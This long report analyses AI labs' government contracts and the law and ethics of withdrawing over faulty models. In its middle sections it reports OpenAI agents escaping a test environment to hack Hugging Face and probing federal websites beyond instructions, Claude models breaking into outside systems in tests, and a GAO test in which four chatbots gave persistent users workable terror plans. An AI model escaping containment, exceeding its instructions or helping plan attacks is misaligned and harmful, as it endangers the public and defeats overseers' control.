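Stanley was trying to persuade a judge that a setback for xAI would hurt national security, so he had a reason to make Grok sound important. His figures measure the volume of work but not its accuracy, and he didn't explain what Grok contributed to each strike. With the filing, the Pentagon was also helping to protect a supplier's power plant from a pollution claim.

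Grok joined GenAI.mil on August 31 with approval at Impact Level 5, which Vincent explains is the highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The standard covers how securely a system stores and processes information, so a model could meet it while giving wrong answers. Vincent reports that in September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that people using Maven had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT and Claude. Michael did not compare their error rates.

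As of late 2026, the military uses Grok on both classified and unclassified systems, and GSA's offer to civilian agencies runs until March 2027. No agency is publicly known to have stopped using Grok because of the failures.

The posts, the images, GSA's approval, Johnson's departure and the use of Grok in Maven are all on record, but accounts of the NSA's findings, the reason for GSA's hesitation in 2025 and Johnson's motives come from anonymous sources. Whether or not those sources are right, the government expanded its use of Grok after two public failures. If they are right, it also did so against the advice of its own specialists. None of this proves that Grok is unfit for the work it now does, because nobody has published a test of it in that work.

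### Companies that drew back

xAI restricted Grok's public features when it had to, but it never offered to stop supplying the government. Other companies have drawn back from government work, usually for a different sort of reason.

**Google and Project Maven (2018).** Google told its staff in June 2018 that it wouldn't renew its contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Employees had protested because they didn't want Google to help the military find people to attack, not because the software worked badly. Better software would have strengthened their objection. Google kept working on the project until the contract expired in 2019. The Pentagon turned to other companies, and the project grew into the Maven software that Grok now runs in.

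**Amazon and police face recognition (2020).** In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people of color. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default setting and that police should use a stricter one. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that Rekognition got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong about 31% of the time, but made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching two faces.

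Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police throughout this argument. It stopped in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, without admitting any fault in the software. It first announced a one-year halt to give Congress time to write rules, and later extended it indefinitely. The evidence of errors had been public for almost two years when Amazon stopped, so it probably wasn't enough by itself to change the company's mind. The halt was also fairly narrow. In early 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition.

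**Microsoft and an Israeli military unit (2025).** On September 25, 2025, the day GSA announced its Grok deal, Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. In August, the Guardian and two partners had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli surveillance agency, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, conducted a review and found evidence for parts of the story.

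The storage had worked as designed, so Microsoft objected only to how it was used. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military. It hadn't discovered the problem on its own. In May it had reported finding no evidence that its technology was being used to harm people in Gaza, partly because it doesn't look at what its customers store.

**Anthropic and autonomous weapons (2026).** Anthropic is the only one of these companies that called its own product inadequate. Amodei doubted that today's models are reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said Anthropic wouldn't knowingly supply something that endangered American soldiers and civilians.

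A calculation shows why fully autonomous weapons need very reliable software. Suppose a swarm of drones scans 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which belong to the enemy, and the model classifies 99% of vehicles correctly. It will pick out 99 of the enemy vehicles and, by mistake, 1% of the other 9,900, which is another 99. Half of the vehicles the swarm attacks will be the wrong ones. A person checking each target might catch most of these mistakes, but fully autonomous weapons attack without that check.

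Soldiers make mistakes too, and a machine that made fewer could save lives, so the disagreement is partly about today's error rates. Amodei's statement didn't give any for Claude. Still, a seller that calls its product too unreliable for a job usually gives up business by saying so, which makes the claim more believable than a boast.

Anthropic didn't refuse military work in general. US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon ended the relationship with Anthropic.

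### When models entered outside systems

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the White House was following the matter. OpenAI temporarily stopped developing its models.

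OpenAI continued selling to the government after one of its GPT-5.6 models took part in an autonomous attack. Within weeks of the attack, by August 4, it had made the GPT-5.6 models available for government work, according to Kelley (2026) in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. A day later, Tucker (2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil at the end of August.

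A second set of incidents involved the government directly. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned the agencies concerned. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents hadn't reached any nonpublic information, and the Education Department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

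Within hours OpenAI paused the training of its newest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. This was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI made it without any public order from the government. But the pause applied only to models that OpenAI was still building, so agencies could keep using the ones they had. No agency is publicly known to have paused a contract over either incident. Trump told reporters that the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

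Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The Pentagon had excluded the company months earlier because of its contract terms, so this case reveals little about how a military customer responds to a fault.

### A covert test of all four labs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) showed in November that Grok isn't the only model with weak safeguards. That spring, its investigators had posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning a terrorist attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four gave them useful information in under 12 hours. Outside experts confirmed that the plans were largely workable.

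Every model had resisted at some point by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. One company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected to something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted. A lab can therefore truthfully report a high refusal rate even though its safeguards fail against anyone who keeps trying.

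All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Anthropic added that it designs its protections assuming that any single one can fail, and it disputed GAO's comparison between the models. GAO didn't reveal which model gave which answers, so readers can't use the results to rank Grok against the others. GAO tested the commercial versions, and a flaw that helps a terrorist is a serious concern for the public but may not affect an official who uses a government edition for tasks such as filling in travel forms.

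### When companies withdrew

| Case | Fault or objection | Who found or raised it | Who acted | Did the firm withdraw? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Helping the military analyze drone footage | Google employees | Google | Yes, when the contract ended | Use |
| Amazon, face recognition, 2020 | Misidentified people; fears about policing | ACLU, academic researchers, protesters | Amazon | Yes, from police use | Both |
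| Grok, security and compliance, 2024–26 | Security concerns; "unsafe compliance" | NSA (by unnamed accounts) and GSA | GSA kept it off USAi; some Pentagon offices reportedly avoided it, but the Pentagon later went ahead | No | Product |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Users of X | xAI took it offline briefly; GSA reportedly delayed a deal | No | Product |
| Microsoft, Israeli unit, 2025 | Mass surveillance of phone calls | Journalists | Microsoft | Yes, for some services | Use |
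| Grok, early 2026 | Sexualized images | Users, campaigners, regulators | xAI limited the tool; other governments investigated or blocked it | No | Product |
| Anthropic, autonomous weapons, 2026 | Model too unreliable | Anthropic | Anthropic refused the use; the Pentagon expelled it | For that use only | Both |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, test break-ins, 2026 | Models entered outside systems | The labs reported them | OpenAI paused development | No | Product |
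| OpenAI, federal websites, 2026 | Agents exceeded instructions | OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI paused training | No | Product |
| All four labs, GAO test, 2026 | Safeguards failed against persistent users | GAO | The labs say they have improved them | No | Product |

In all four cases where a company drew back, it objected at least partly to what the customer was doing or wanted to do. Where the only problem was a fault in the product, the company repaired or restricted it and kept selling to the government. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards comes closest to an exception, but Anthropic acted on a government order and restored both models within weeks.

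This difference isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. A company can hope to fix a fault in days or weeks, so leaving the customer may seem excessive, whereas improving the software won't resolve an objection to surveillance. But in early 2026 GSA's team described much the same weakness in Grok that Musk had admitted in July 2025, which suggests that the repairs hadn't fixed the underlying problem.

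Government customers seldom forced a resolution either. Unnamed sources said that the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok under the Biden administration and that the NSA's review deterred some other Pentagon offices. GSA reportedly delayed a deal in 2025 and left Grok off USAi. But GSA offered Grok to every agency for 42 cents, and the Pentagon later accepted it for classified networks. The Pentagon acted much more forcefully against Anthropic for restricting how its AI could be used.

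Ten rows are too few to support a general rule, and three of them concern Grok. The table also leaves out private decisions. An agency that finds a model useless in a trial can let the contract lapse, and a lab can turn down a project without telling anyone. The "cause" column relies mostly on the companies' own explanations, and a company would rather say that it left on principle than admit that its product was bad, especially if the admission could hurt its next bid. A serious error by a model on a classified network would probably be classified too.

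## Whether a company can withdraw from a government contract

Google left Project Maven by letting its contract expire. A lab that learned of a serious fault in the middle of a contract would find it harder to withdraw, because it would need a legal way to end the contract early and might be unable to switch the model off. Someone would also have to tell the lab about the fault first.

### Learning of the fault

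A lab can find some faults by testing its own model, but it is much less likely to find those that appear only in use, particularly on classified networks. For example, after a US strike killed 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with it. That is plausible, since Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude Gov. OpenAI's cloud setup probably lets it see more, but not everything.

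Even a lab that knew its model had played a part would need to know how. Suppose a model wrongly listed a building as a military site. It might have misread a satellite photograph, which would be a fault in the product. Or it might have accurately summarized a database that was ten years out of date. To tell which had happened, the lab would need the material officers gave the model, its answer and a record of what the officers did with that answer.

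Amodei added that if the military had used Claude, that use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A strike that people order is neither. So the red lines would have given Anthropic no reason to withdraw, even if Claude had contributed to the mistake. A lab that wanted the right to withdraw over deadly errors would need a separate contract term about how well the model performs.

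Civilian agencies may also limit what a lab can see of how its model is used. In March 2026, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause, called for "eyes off" handling of government data. A seller's staff could read the data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident, and the seller couldn't use the data to inform its "strategy, operations or other business decisions". Read literally, the second restriction could stop a lab from withdrawing over misuse it had noticed in an agency's prompts. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that a revised draft in June kept similar restrictions.

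### Leaving a standard contract

Under a standard federal contract, the government can terminate for its own convenience, without showing that the contractor did anything wrong. It pays for the work done so far and some of the cost of stopping. The contractor has no matching right to terminate, and must generally keep working during a dispute.

A lab that stopped anyway would be in breach. The agency could terminate the contract for cause and charge the lab the extra cost of a replacement. Suppose an agency pays $3 million a year for a model, the lab leaves with eight months left on the contract, and the cheapest substitute costs $4.5 million a year. The lab would owe about $1 million, which a company with billions in revenue could easily pay. The lab might worry more about having the termination on its record, which officials check before they award new contracts.

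The lab also has less drastic ways to withdraw. It can show the agency its evidence and ask to end the contract by agreement, which a sensible official might welcome if the model is dangerous. It can stop work if the government has seriously breached the contract, but it risks a court later disagreeing that the government did so. GSA's standard catalogue contract has also long let either side cancel with 30 days' notice, though the seller must still fill the orders it has accepted.

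The lab's own terms of service may also help it withdraw. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* explains that the government has traditionally bought commercial software on the seller's standard license, after removing any terms that conflict with federal law. A lab's usual right to cut off customers who break its usage policy could therefore survive in a government contract. But that right doesn't obviously apply when the customer has followed the policy and the problem is with the model.

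Some of these rules may change. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the council responsible for the procurement regulations has proposed new text on contract terminations as part of its wider rewrite.

### Leaving an Other Transaction agreement

The labs' July 2025 awards were Other Transaction agreements, so most of these rules don't apply to them. The Contract Disputes Act, which sets out the standard dispute process, doesn't cover such agreements. Tillipman explains that the parties have only the termination rights they negotiated, so one lab could have the right to leave with a month's notice while another has no right to leave.

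The Intercept's reporting on the released agreements, many of them heavily redacted, focuses on what the labs must deliver, so it doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth. OpenAI's stated right to end its later agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms wouldn't cover a fault in OpenAI's own model, because that isn't a breach by the Pentagon. OpenAI would need another clause to withdraw over a deficient product.

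It wouldn't be hard to write a clause that lets a lab suspend a particular use if the error rate on an agreed test rises above a set figure, provided that the lab gives notice and helps the customer switch to something else. Without such a clause, a lab could still wait for its contract to expire. The July 2025 awards were for two years, so they end in July 2027 unless the parties have extended them.

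### The Defense Production Act

A right to terminate might not be enough if the government badly wanted to keep the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. She concludes that "termination may not be available" in national security work.

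The most likely of those powers is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and to fill them before other customers' orders. Willfully refusing is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

To keep its access to the model, the Pentagon would place a priority order. The rules allow a supplier to reject such an order in a few situations, for example if it doesn't sell the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model without its usual restrictions is a product it has never sold. This argument would be weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Claude Gov had no technical barrier enforcing Anthropic's two limits, so the Pentagon could say it was ordering the same software under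 a contract without them. OpenAI would have to change its filters, which looks more like making a new product.

A lab that withdrew because of a fault in its model couldn't easily claim that it didn't sell the product, since it had been selling it until it withdrew. It could warn the Pentagon that the model was unreliable, but the Act doesn't stop the government from ordering a product that its maker considers inferior.

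The Pentagon chose the supply chain designation instead of an order, so the courts in Anthropic's cases didn't have to decide these questions. In any case, the Act would work better for keeping an existing model in service than for getting a good new one, because researchers can resign.

### GSA's clause on "any lawful Government purpose"

On the civilian side, GSA came close to adding much stricter terms to its standard contracts. Its March draft would have given the government an "irrevocable" license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. A lab couldn't have withdrawn permission for a use it came to regret, and the clause would have overridden any conflicting terms of service.

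The draft also said that a system must not refuse requests because of the seller's "discretionary policies". It didn't require the seller to retrain the model, so a refusal learned in training could stay even though the lab couldn't add a filter on top. Lawyers at Baker Botts saw a conflict with another part of the clause, which required truthful answers, because labs often block a subject when the model can't answer reliably. If a lab discovered that its model gave wrong drug doses for small children and added a filter to block those questions until it could fix the fault, a veterans' hospital might welcome the filter, but under the March draft an agency could have called it a breach. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) similarly says that a lab couldn't have relied on its standard safety guardrails to turn down a government request.

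An agency that wanted the filter could still have kept it if the seller agreed, because the March draft let the two change the license terms for a particular order.

Companies objected strongly, and GSA dropped both provisions from the version it proposed on June 17. That version limited the government's license to the purposes in the contract. GSA issued a final clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the clause's main changes and does not mention a return of either provision.

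The final clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, a policy that GSA can use before it completes formal rulemaking. It covers new contracts in which the government buys AI, and officials may add it to existing ones. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the clause still takes precedence over a seller's conflicting policies and terms of service. GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts on November 6. Sellers normally get 60 days to accept such a change, and a lab that disliked the terms could leave at that point.

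Two parts of the final clause directly affect withdrawal. The government may suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the seller dealt with the performance problem. A seller must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards, makes it more biased or makes it less accurate. A lab could therefore get a bad model out of use fairly quickly and lawfully by reporting the problem, but only if the agency decided to stop using the model. The seven-day rule covers only changes, so a lab that discovered a fault present from the start might not have to report it under that rule.

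### Bias rules and the cost of removal

In its drafts, GSA also tried to carry out Trump's July 2025 order against "woke" AI. A model would have to be truthful and "nonpartisan", and an agency could test it for bias without showing the seller the questions. If the agency terminated a contract because the model failed, the seller would have to pay the reasonable costs of taking the system out of service.

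| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
| Decommissioning costs | No limit | Percentage cap chosen by the contracting officer; seller pays only if it fails to fix the fault after written notice | No more than 25% of the affected order |

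Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) called the June changes to the cost rule a meaningful improvement for contractors. But the June draft was stricter about bias. A software trade group told GSA that the stricter requirement was "infeasible" because language models work by probability and can't guarantee factual accuracy. In NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*, Tillipman called the costs "a huge penalty" for breaking such a vague rule. Thayer, who supported the government against Anthropic, thought the companies understood the terms perfectly well, but he agreed that GSA needed to work out how to enforce them.

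The final clause removed most mentions of the "Unbiased AI Principles". Tillipman's reaction gave Will (2026) its title, *'Hallelujah'*. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an official could still use the looser wording to pressure a seller.

The costs under the final clause are modest. On a $4 million order, a lab would pay at most $1 million for decommissioning. If the clause applied to a 42-cent order for Grok, xAI would owe at most about ten cents. Under both drafts, a lab would have owed these costs only for a bias failure. A lab that left because its model was unreliable wouldn't have owed them, though it could still have owed ordinary damages for breach.

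### Billing for a known fault

A lab that finds a fault and does not disclose it may have to pay much more under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. The Act applies to Other Transaction agreements as well as standard contracts.

Suppose a lab charges an agency $200,000 a month for a model that looks for fraudulent medical bills. The lab promises in the contract that the model will wrongly flag no more than 2% of honest bills, and it states on every invoice that the service meets the contract. In March the lab's engineers find that an update has raised the rate to 8%. A manager tells them to keep quiet until they have a fix, and the lab sends six more invoices before one of the engineers reports the problem.

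The government would have to prove three things, and Fina and Suzor explain why each can be difficult with AI:

- **The claim was false.** This is easy here because the contract gave a number. If it had promised only a "highly accurate" model, the lawyers could argue about it for years.
- **The lab knew.** Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard count too. A lab might say that the errors emerged unpredictably and that nobody fully understands how the model works, but the manager's instruction would defeat that defense.
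- **The fault was material**, which broadly means that the agency would have refused to pay had it known.

The agency paid $1.2 million on those six invoices. If a court decided that the faulty service was worth half its price, the loss would be $600,000. The Act would triple that to $1.8 million and add a penalty of more than $13,000 for each false invoice. The engineer could sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so a lab can't count on its staff to stay silent.

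The lab could have avoided most of this without withdrawing. If it had told the agency in March and the agency had kept paying, the case would probably have failed. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that when the government pays in full despite knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. Later disclosure can still help, because a court may award double damages instead of triple if a company reports within 30 days of learning the facts and cooperates fully.

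The same rule would make it hard to sue xAI over Grok's public failures, since the government knew about them and kept buying. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a fault that only xAI knew about.

Fina and Suzor also point out that the model in dispute may no longer exist by the time a case reaches court. A lab that replaces a faulty version should therefore keep a copy of that version and its test results.

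### Resellers and installed models

Many labs supply the government through another company, in which case withdrawal involves at least two contracts. Palantir supplied Claude to the military under its own agreement with the Pentagon and had a separate commercial agreement with Anthropic. A lab could end its deal with the middleman, but the middleman might still owe the government a working system and could sue the lab for leaving it without one. The lab might also have agreed to a longer notice period with the middleman than it would have accepted from the government.

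Pullin and colleagues note that an AI provider may be supporting a federal contract without knowing it, for instance when a consulting firm uses a commercial chatbot to prepare reports for an agency. The final GSA clause no longer covers tools that a contractor uses only internally. For products that do reach the government, a contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data, so more providers will probably find out that they are supporting a federal contract.

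Installed software is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because it controlled access to them, but it couldn't do that with the copies of Claude on classified networks. It could refuse to send updates, withdraw its engineers and say that the license had ended, but the old version would still run, without repairs from Anthropic.

The removal of Claude gives some idea of how long a full withdrawal takes. The Pentagon set a 180-day deadline that expired at the beginning of September, but the work took about a month longer. The removal therefore took about seven months, even though the customer wanted to finish it and the supplier had offered to help. Offices had to get the replacement models cleared for secret data, connect them to existing software and check that they could do the same work. A lab that wanted to leave while the customer wanted it to stay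 should expect at least as long.

### Leaving in part

Instead of withdrawing completely, a lab can usually block one use, such as picking targets or judging benefit claims, and continue to supply the rest. This works best when the contract already names the use, as Anthropic's did. Under an "any lawful use" term, the Pentagon could object that a new filter takes away something it has paid for, and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling suggests that a court might let it exclude a lab for insisting on the filter. The Pentagon might not welcome such a filter, given the disputed draft, reported by The Intercept, in which it asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". A lab also can't add a filter to a model it no longer controls.

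Rolling back to an earlier version makes more sense when an update caused the fault. A lab can do this in minutes on its own cloud, but on a classified network it can only offer the older version, because the Pentagon decides what to install. GSA's March draft would also have slowed labs down. It asked them to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new model alongside the old one for 30 days before the old one was removed. That is a sensible protection against sudden changes unless the old model is the dangerous one. A rollback also can't fix a fault that every version shares, and Grok's tendency to comply with harmful requests may be such a fault.

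Declining renewal is the safest choice legally, but the lab may have to wait longer than it expects. Many federal contracts run for one year with a government option to extend for several more, and the seller must keep supplying if the government uses it. The newer civilian deals look easier to leave. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA's October agreement gives agencies 40% off Claude usage with no minimum purchase. An agency that pays only for the words processed can also switch to another model fairly easily if Anthropic doesn't renew.

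| Option | Legal footing | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal from a standard contract | Weak, unless the agency agrees or has seriously broken the contract | Damages for the replacement; a bad record; possible compulsion under the Defense Production Act |
| Full withdrawal from an Other Transaction agreement | Depends on the termination terms the lab negotiated | Ranges from very little to a claim for breach; same risk of compulsion |
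| Withdrawal through a reseller | Depends on the commercial contract | A possible lawsuit from the reseller; installed copies may keep running |
| Asking the agency to suspend use | Strong under GSA's final clause, since the government may suspend at any time | Lost sales and some embarrassment; much lower risk under the False Claims Act |
| Blocking one use | Strong if the contract forbids the use; doubtful under an "any lawful use" term | A dispute with the customer and possible exclusion from Pentagon work |
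| Rolling back a version | Usually good if the older version still meets the contract | Weaker performance; useless if the older version has the same fault |
| Declining renewal | Strong once the government has no options left to extend | Future sales, and months or years in which the faulty model stays in use |

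## Whether a company should withdraw

A lab that can legally leave a contract still has to decide whether leaving would do any good. Suppose a lab supplies the military with a model that translates intercepted messages. The lab's engineers discover that the model sometimes drops the word "not" when translating one dialect, so "we will not attack" becomes "we will attack". Officers use the translations to decide whom to strike, and nobody knows how long a fix will take.

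### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

The simplest reason to withdraw is that a company shouldn't supply something it believes is unsafe for the job. Warning the customer only partly deals with this, because an army can accept a risk to its own operations, but the people who might die because of a bad translation haven't agreed to that risk.

Staying in a contract can also hurt a lab's credibility. Labs ask lawmakers and the public to take their warnings about AI seriously. If a lab calls its translator unreliable but keeps charging for it, people may reasonably conclude that the fault is minor or that the warning was for show. Withdrawing makes the warning easier to believe because the lab gives up revenue.

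A withdrawal can also inform the public, but only if the lab explains it, and secrecy rules may stop the lab from describing a fault on a classified network. If the lab is free to speak, it could publish the fault and keep the contract, so leaving would mainly add evidence that it means what it says.

The usual argument against withdrawing is that another company will take the contract, perhaps with a worse model. Withdrawal may also harm users who depend on the old one. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Palantir sells the software, so he has a reason to make it sound impressive. But if he is even roughly right, a headquarters that lost its AI couldn't return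 to the old method by the next morning.

A faulty product is more dangerous at this speed. A rate of 1,000 strikes in four hours leaves about 14 seconds per strike, which is too little time for anyone to check a translation.

Finally, a lab that leaves may lose the access it needs to fix the fault. How much this matters depends on the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what users typed into Claude Gov, so a lab that stayed on a similar network could deliver a repair but couldn't observe how it worked in use.

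### The replacement argument

The claim that a lab should stay because something worse would replace it is easier to judge as a sum. It has four parts:

- *h* is the expected harm if the lab stays and its faulty model remains in use.
- *r* is the expected harm from whatever replaces the model.
- *s* is the harm caused by the switch, such as messages that go unread while officers learn new software.
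- *b* is the harm avoided elsewhere because of the example the lab sets. Other labs might check their own translators, for instance.

Staying causes *h* of harm and withdrawing causes *r* + *s* − *b*, so withdrawing does less harm if *h* > *r* + *s* − *b*.

In an invented example, *h* = 10, *r* = 8 and *s* = 3. If nobody follows the lab's example, *b* = 0, and leaving does 11 units of harm against 10 for staying. The lab should stay, even though the replacement is a better translator, because switching does 3 units of harm and the better translation prevents only 2. If the lab's example prevents 2 units of harm elsewhere, leaving does only 9, and the lab should go. The two choices do equal harm when *b* = 1.

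The answer also depends on how far ahead the lab looks, because the switch does harm only once, while a bad translator does harm for as long as it runs. If the numbers above cover one year, then over two years staying does 20 units of harm and leaving does 8 + 8 + 3 = 19, so the lab should leave even if nobody copies it. If the lab could repair the model after six months, *h* for the first year would fall from 10 to about 5, which favors staying.

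All of this assumes that another model will replace this one. If the officers would go back to human translators instead, *r* is the harm from the translators' mistakes and delays, which could be greater or smaller than the harm from a machine's.

Khlaaf's objection to risk forecasts applies here too, because the lab would be estimating numbers that determine whether it keeps a customer. Labs also tend to think well of their own models. If the true value of *r* is 6 and the lab guesses 8, it will stay when leaving would have done only 9 units of harm. A lab whose founders think their competitors are reckless could use the argument to justify staying despite almost any fault.

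### Answering for one's own acts

Some people would not decide this by adding up the consequences. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams told the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

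On this view, *r* is harm that another company and the government would cause by their own decisions, so the first lab can't use it to justify continuing. Likewise, a pharmacist who knows that some pills are contaminated can't justify selling them by pointing out that another shop sells worse ones.

The lab would still be at least partly responsible for *s*, because its departure causes that harm. With the invented numbers, it would compare 10 with 3 and leave, but it should give notice and help with the handover.

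The sum can also mislead in practice when several labs use it. Suppose four labs sell translators that omit the word "not" equally often. Each lab sets *r* equal to its own *h* of 10, adds 3 for the switch, and decides to stay because 13 is more than 10. Each lab's arithmetic is correct, but the military keeps using a kind of translator that it would have to give up if all four refused.

But every model makes mistakes, so a rule against supplying unsafe products would end all sales unless someone decided how unsafe is too unsafe. Following the rule could also lead to civilian deaths if the replacement is worse. The view is most convincing when the fault is grave and the victims had no say, as with the translator. For a model that sometimes misfiles travel claims, comparing the likely outcomes of staying and withdrawing seems a sensible guide.

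### After the Pentagon removed Claude

The removal of Claude in 2026 is an imperfect test of the replacement argument. Anthropic lost its place over two uses it had forbidden, and it had not called Claude deficient for the work Claude was already doing. The case therefore provides little evidence about *h*, but some about the other three quantities.

xAI and OpenAI both agreed to classified work that February, so the Pentagon had willing suppliers almost at once, but moving the work took much longer. According to Roytburg, the Pentagon said in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. In September, when about 90% of the classified work had moved, Emil Michael told reporters that the Maven work had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. On October 11 Sankar said that Claude had "already been replaced", and named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google,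 as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can download and run themselves.

Sankar also said that the change had no operational impact, which would make *s* close to zero. He isn't neutral, since he credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models. Michael, who said the transition had "been great", had led the negotiations with Anthropic. Neither man gave figures for errors or delays.

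The switch was also about as gradual as it could be. The philosopher Michael Gregory writes in the Miami Herald (*From oversight to coercion*) that US forces were still using Claude to choose targets in Iran a week after the ban. Amodei had offered to keep supplying the models "at nominal cost", with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took. A lab that switched off a faulty model overnight should expect to do more harm.

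Whether the replacements were worse is less clear. Early in the year, government reviewers had safety concerns about Grok, and analysts told The Wall Street Journal that many in the industry considered Claude more reliable. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions that the NSA reportedly used Mythos despite the ban, which suggests that at least one agency didn't think other models could match it for every purpose. By September, though, Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude.

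One official told Vincent that finishing a task took 20 minutes with Claude at home and four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacks, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to email. Claude would have been slow there too, so the comparison is not strong evidence against its replacements.

Michael's preference for newer models points to a limit on the replacement argument. Models improve so quickly that a replacement may be worse in March but better by September. A lab that stays because its rivals are worse should check every few months whether they still are.

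The switch also left the Pentagon with several suppliers, a benefit easily left out of the sum. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The next departure should be less disruptive, and the lab that leaves will have less bargaining power.

### Whether rivals followed Anthropic's example

Anthropic's refusal had little visible effect on its rivals' terms. Before the ban, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use their tools in any "lawful" scenario, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Afterward, xAI kept to that position. OpenAI announced limits similar to Anthropic's but still accepted all lawful uses, and The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered no proof that the limits would hold. Google then accepted looser terms than OpenAI's.

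Rivals therefore copied some of Anthropic's words but not its insistence on a binding ban. OpenAI might have announced the same limits anyway, since Altman had told staff before the deal that he shared them. This is weak evidence that *b* is large.

Gregory explains the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by giving way, though all would do better if everyone held firm. A lab that keeps its safeguards can't be sure that the others will, and if they don't, it loses the work without making anyone safer. Gregory adds that the government keeps the labs in this dilemma through the incentives it offers, and he cites contracts worth billions of dollars. But the labs' 2025 awards were far smaller, so the threat of punishment is probably the stronger incentive. Other labs can see what happened to Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions in lost business,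 according to Defense News.

A government that punishes one lab severely enough could even make *b* negative, because rival labs would learn to keep quiet about their limits or to have none.

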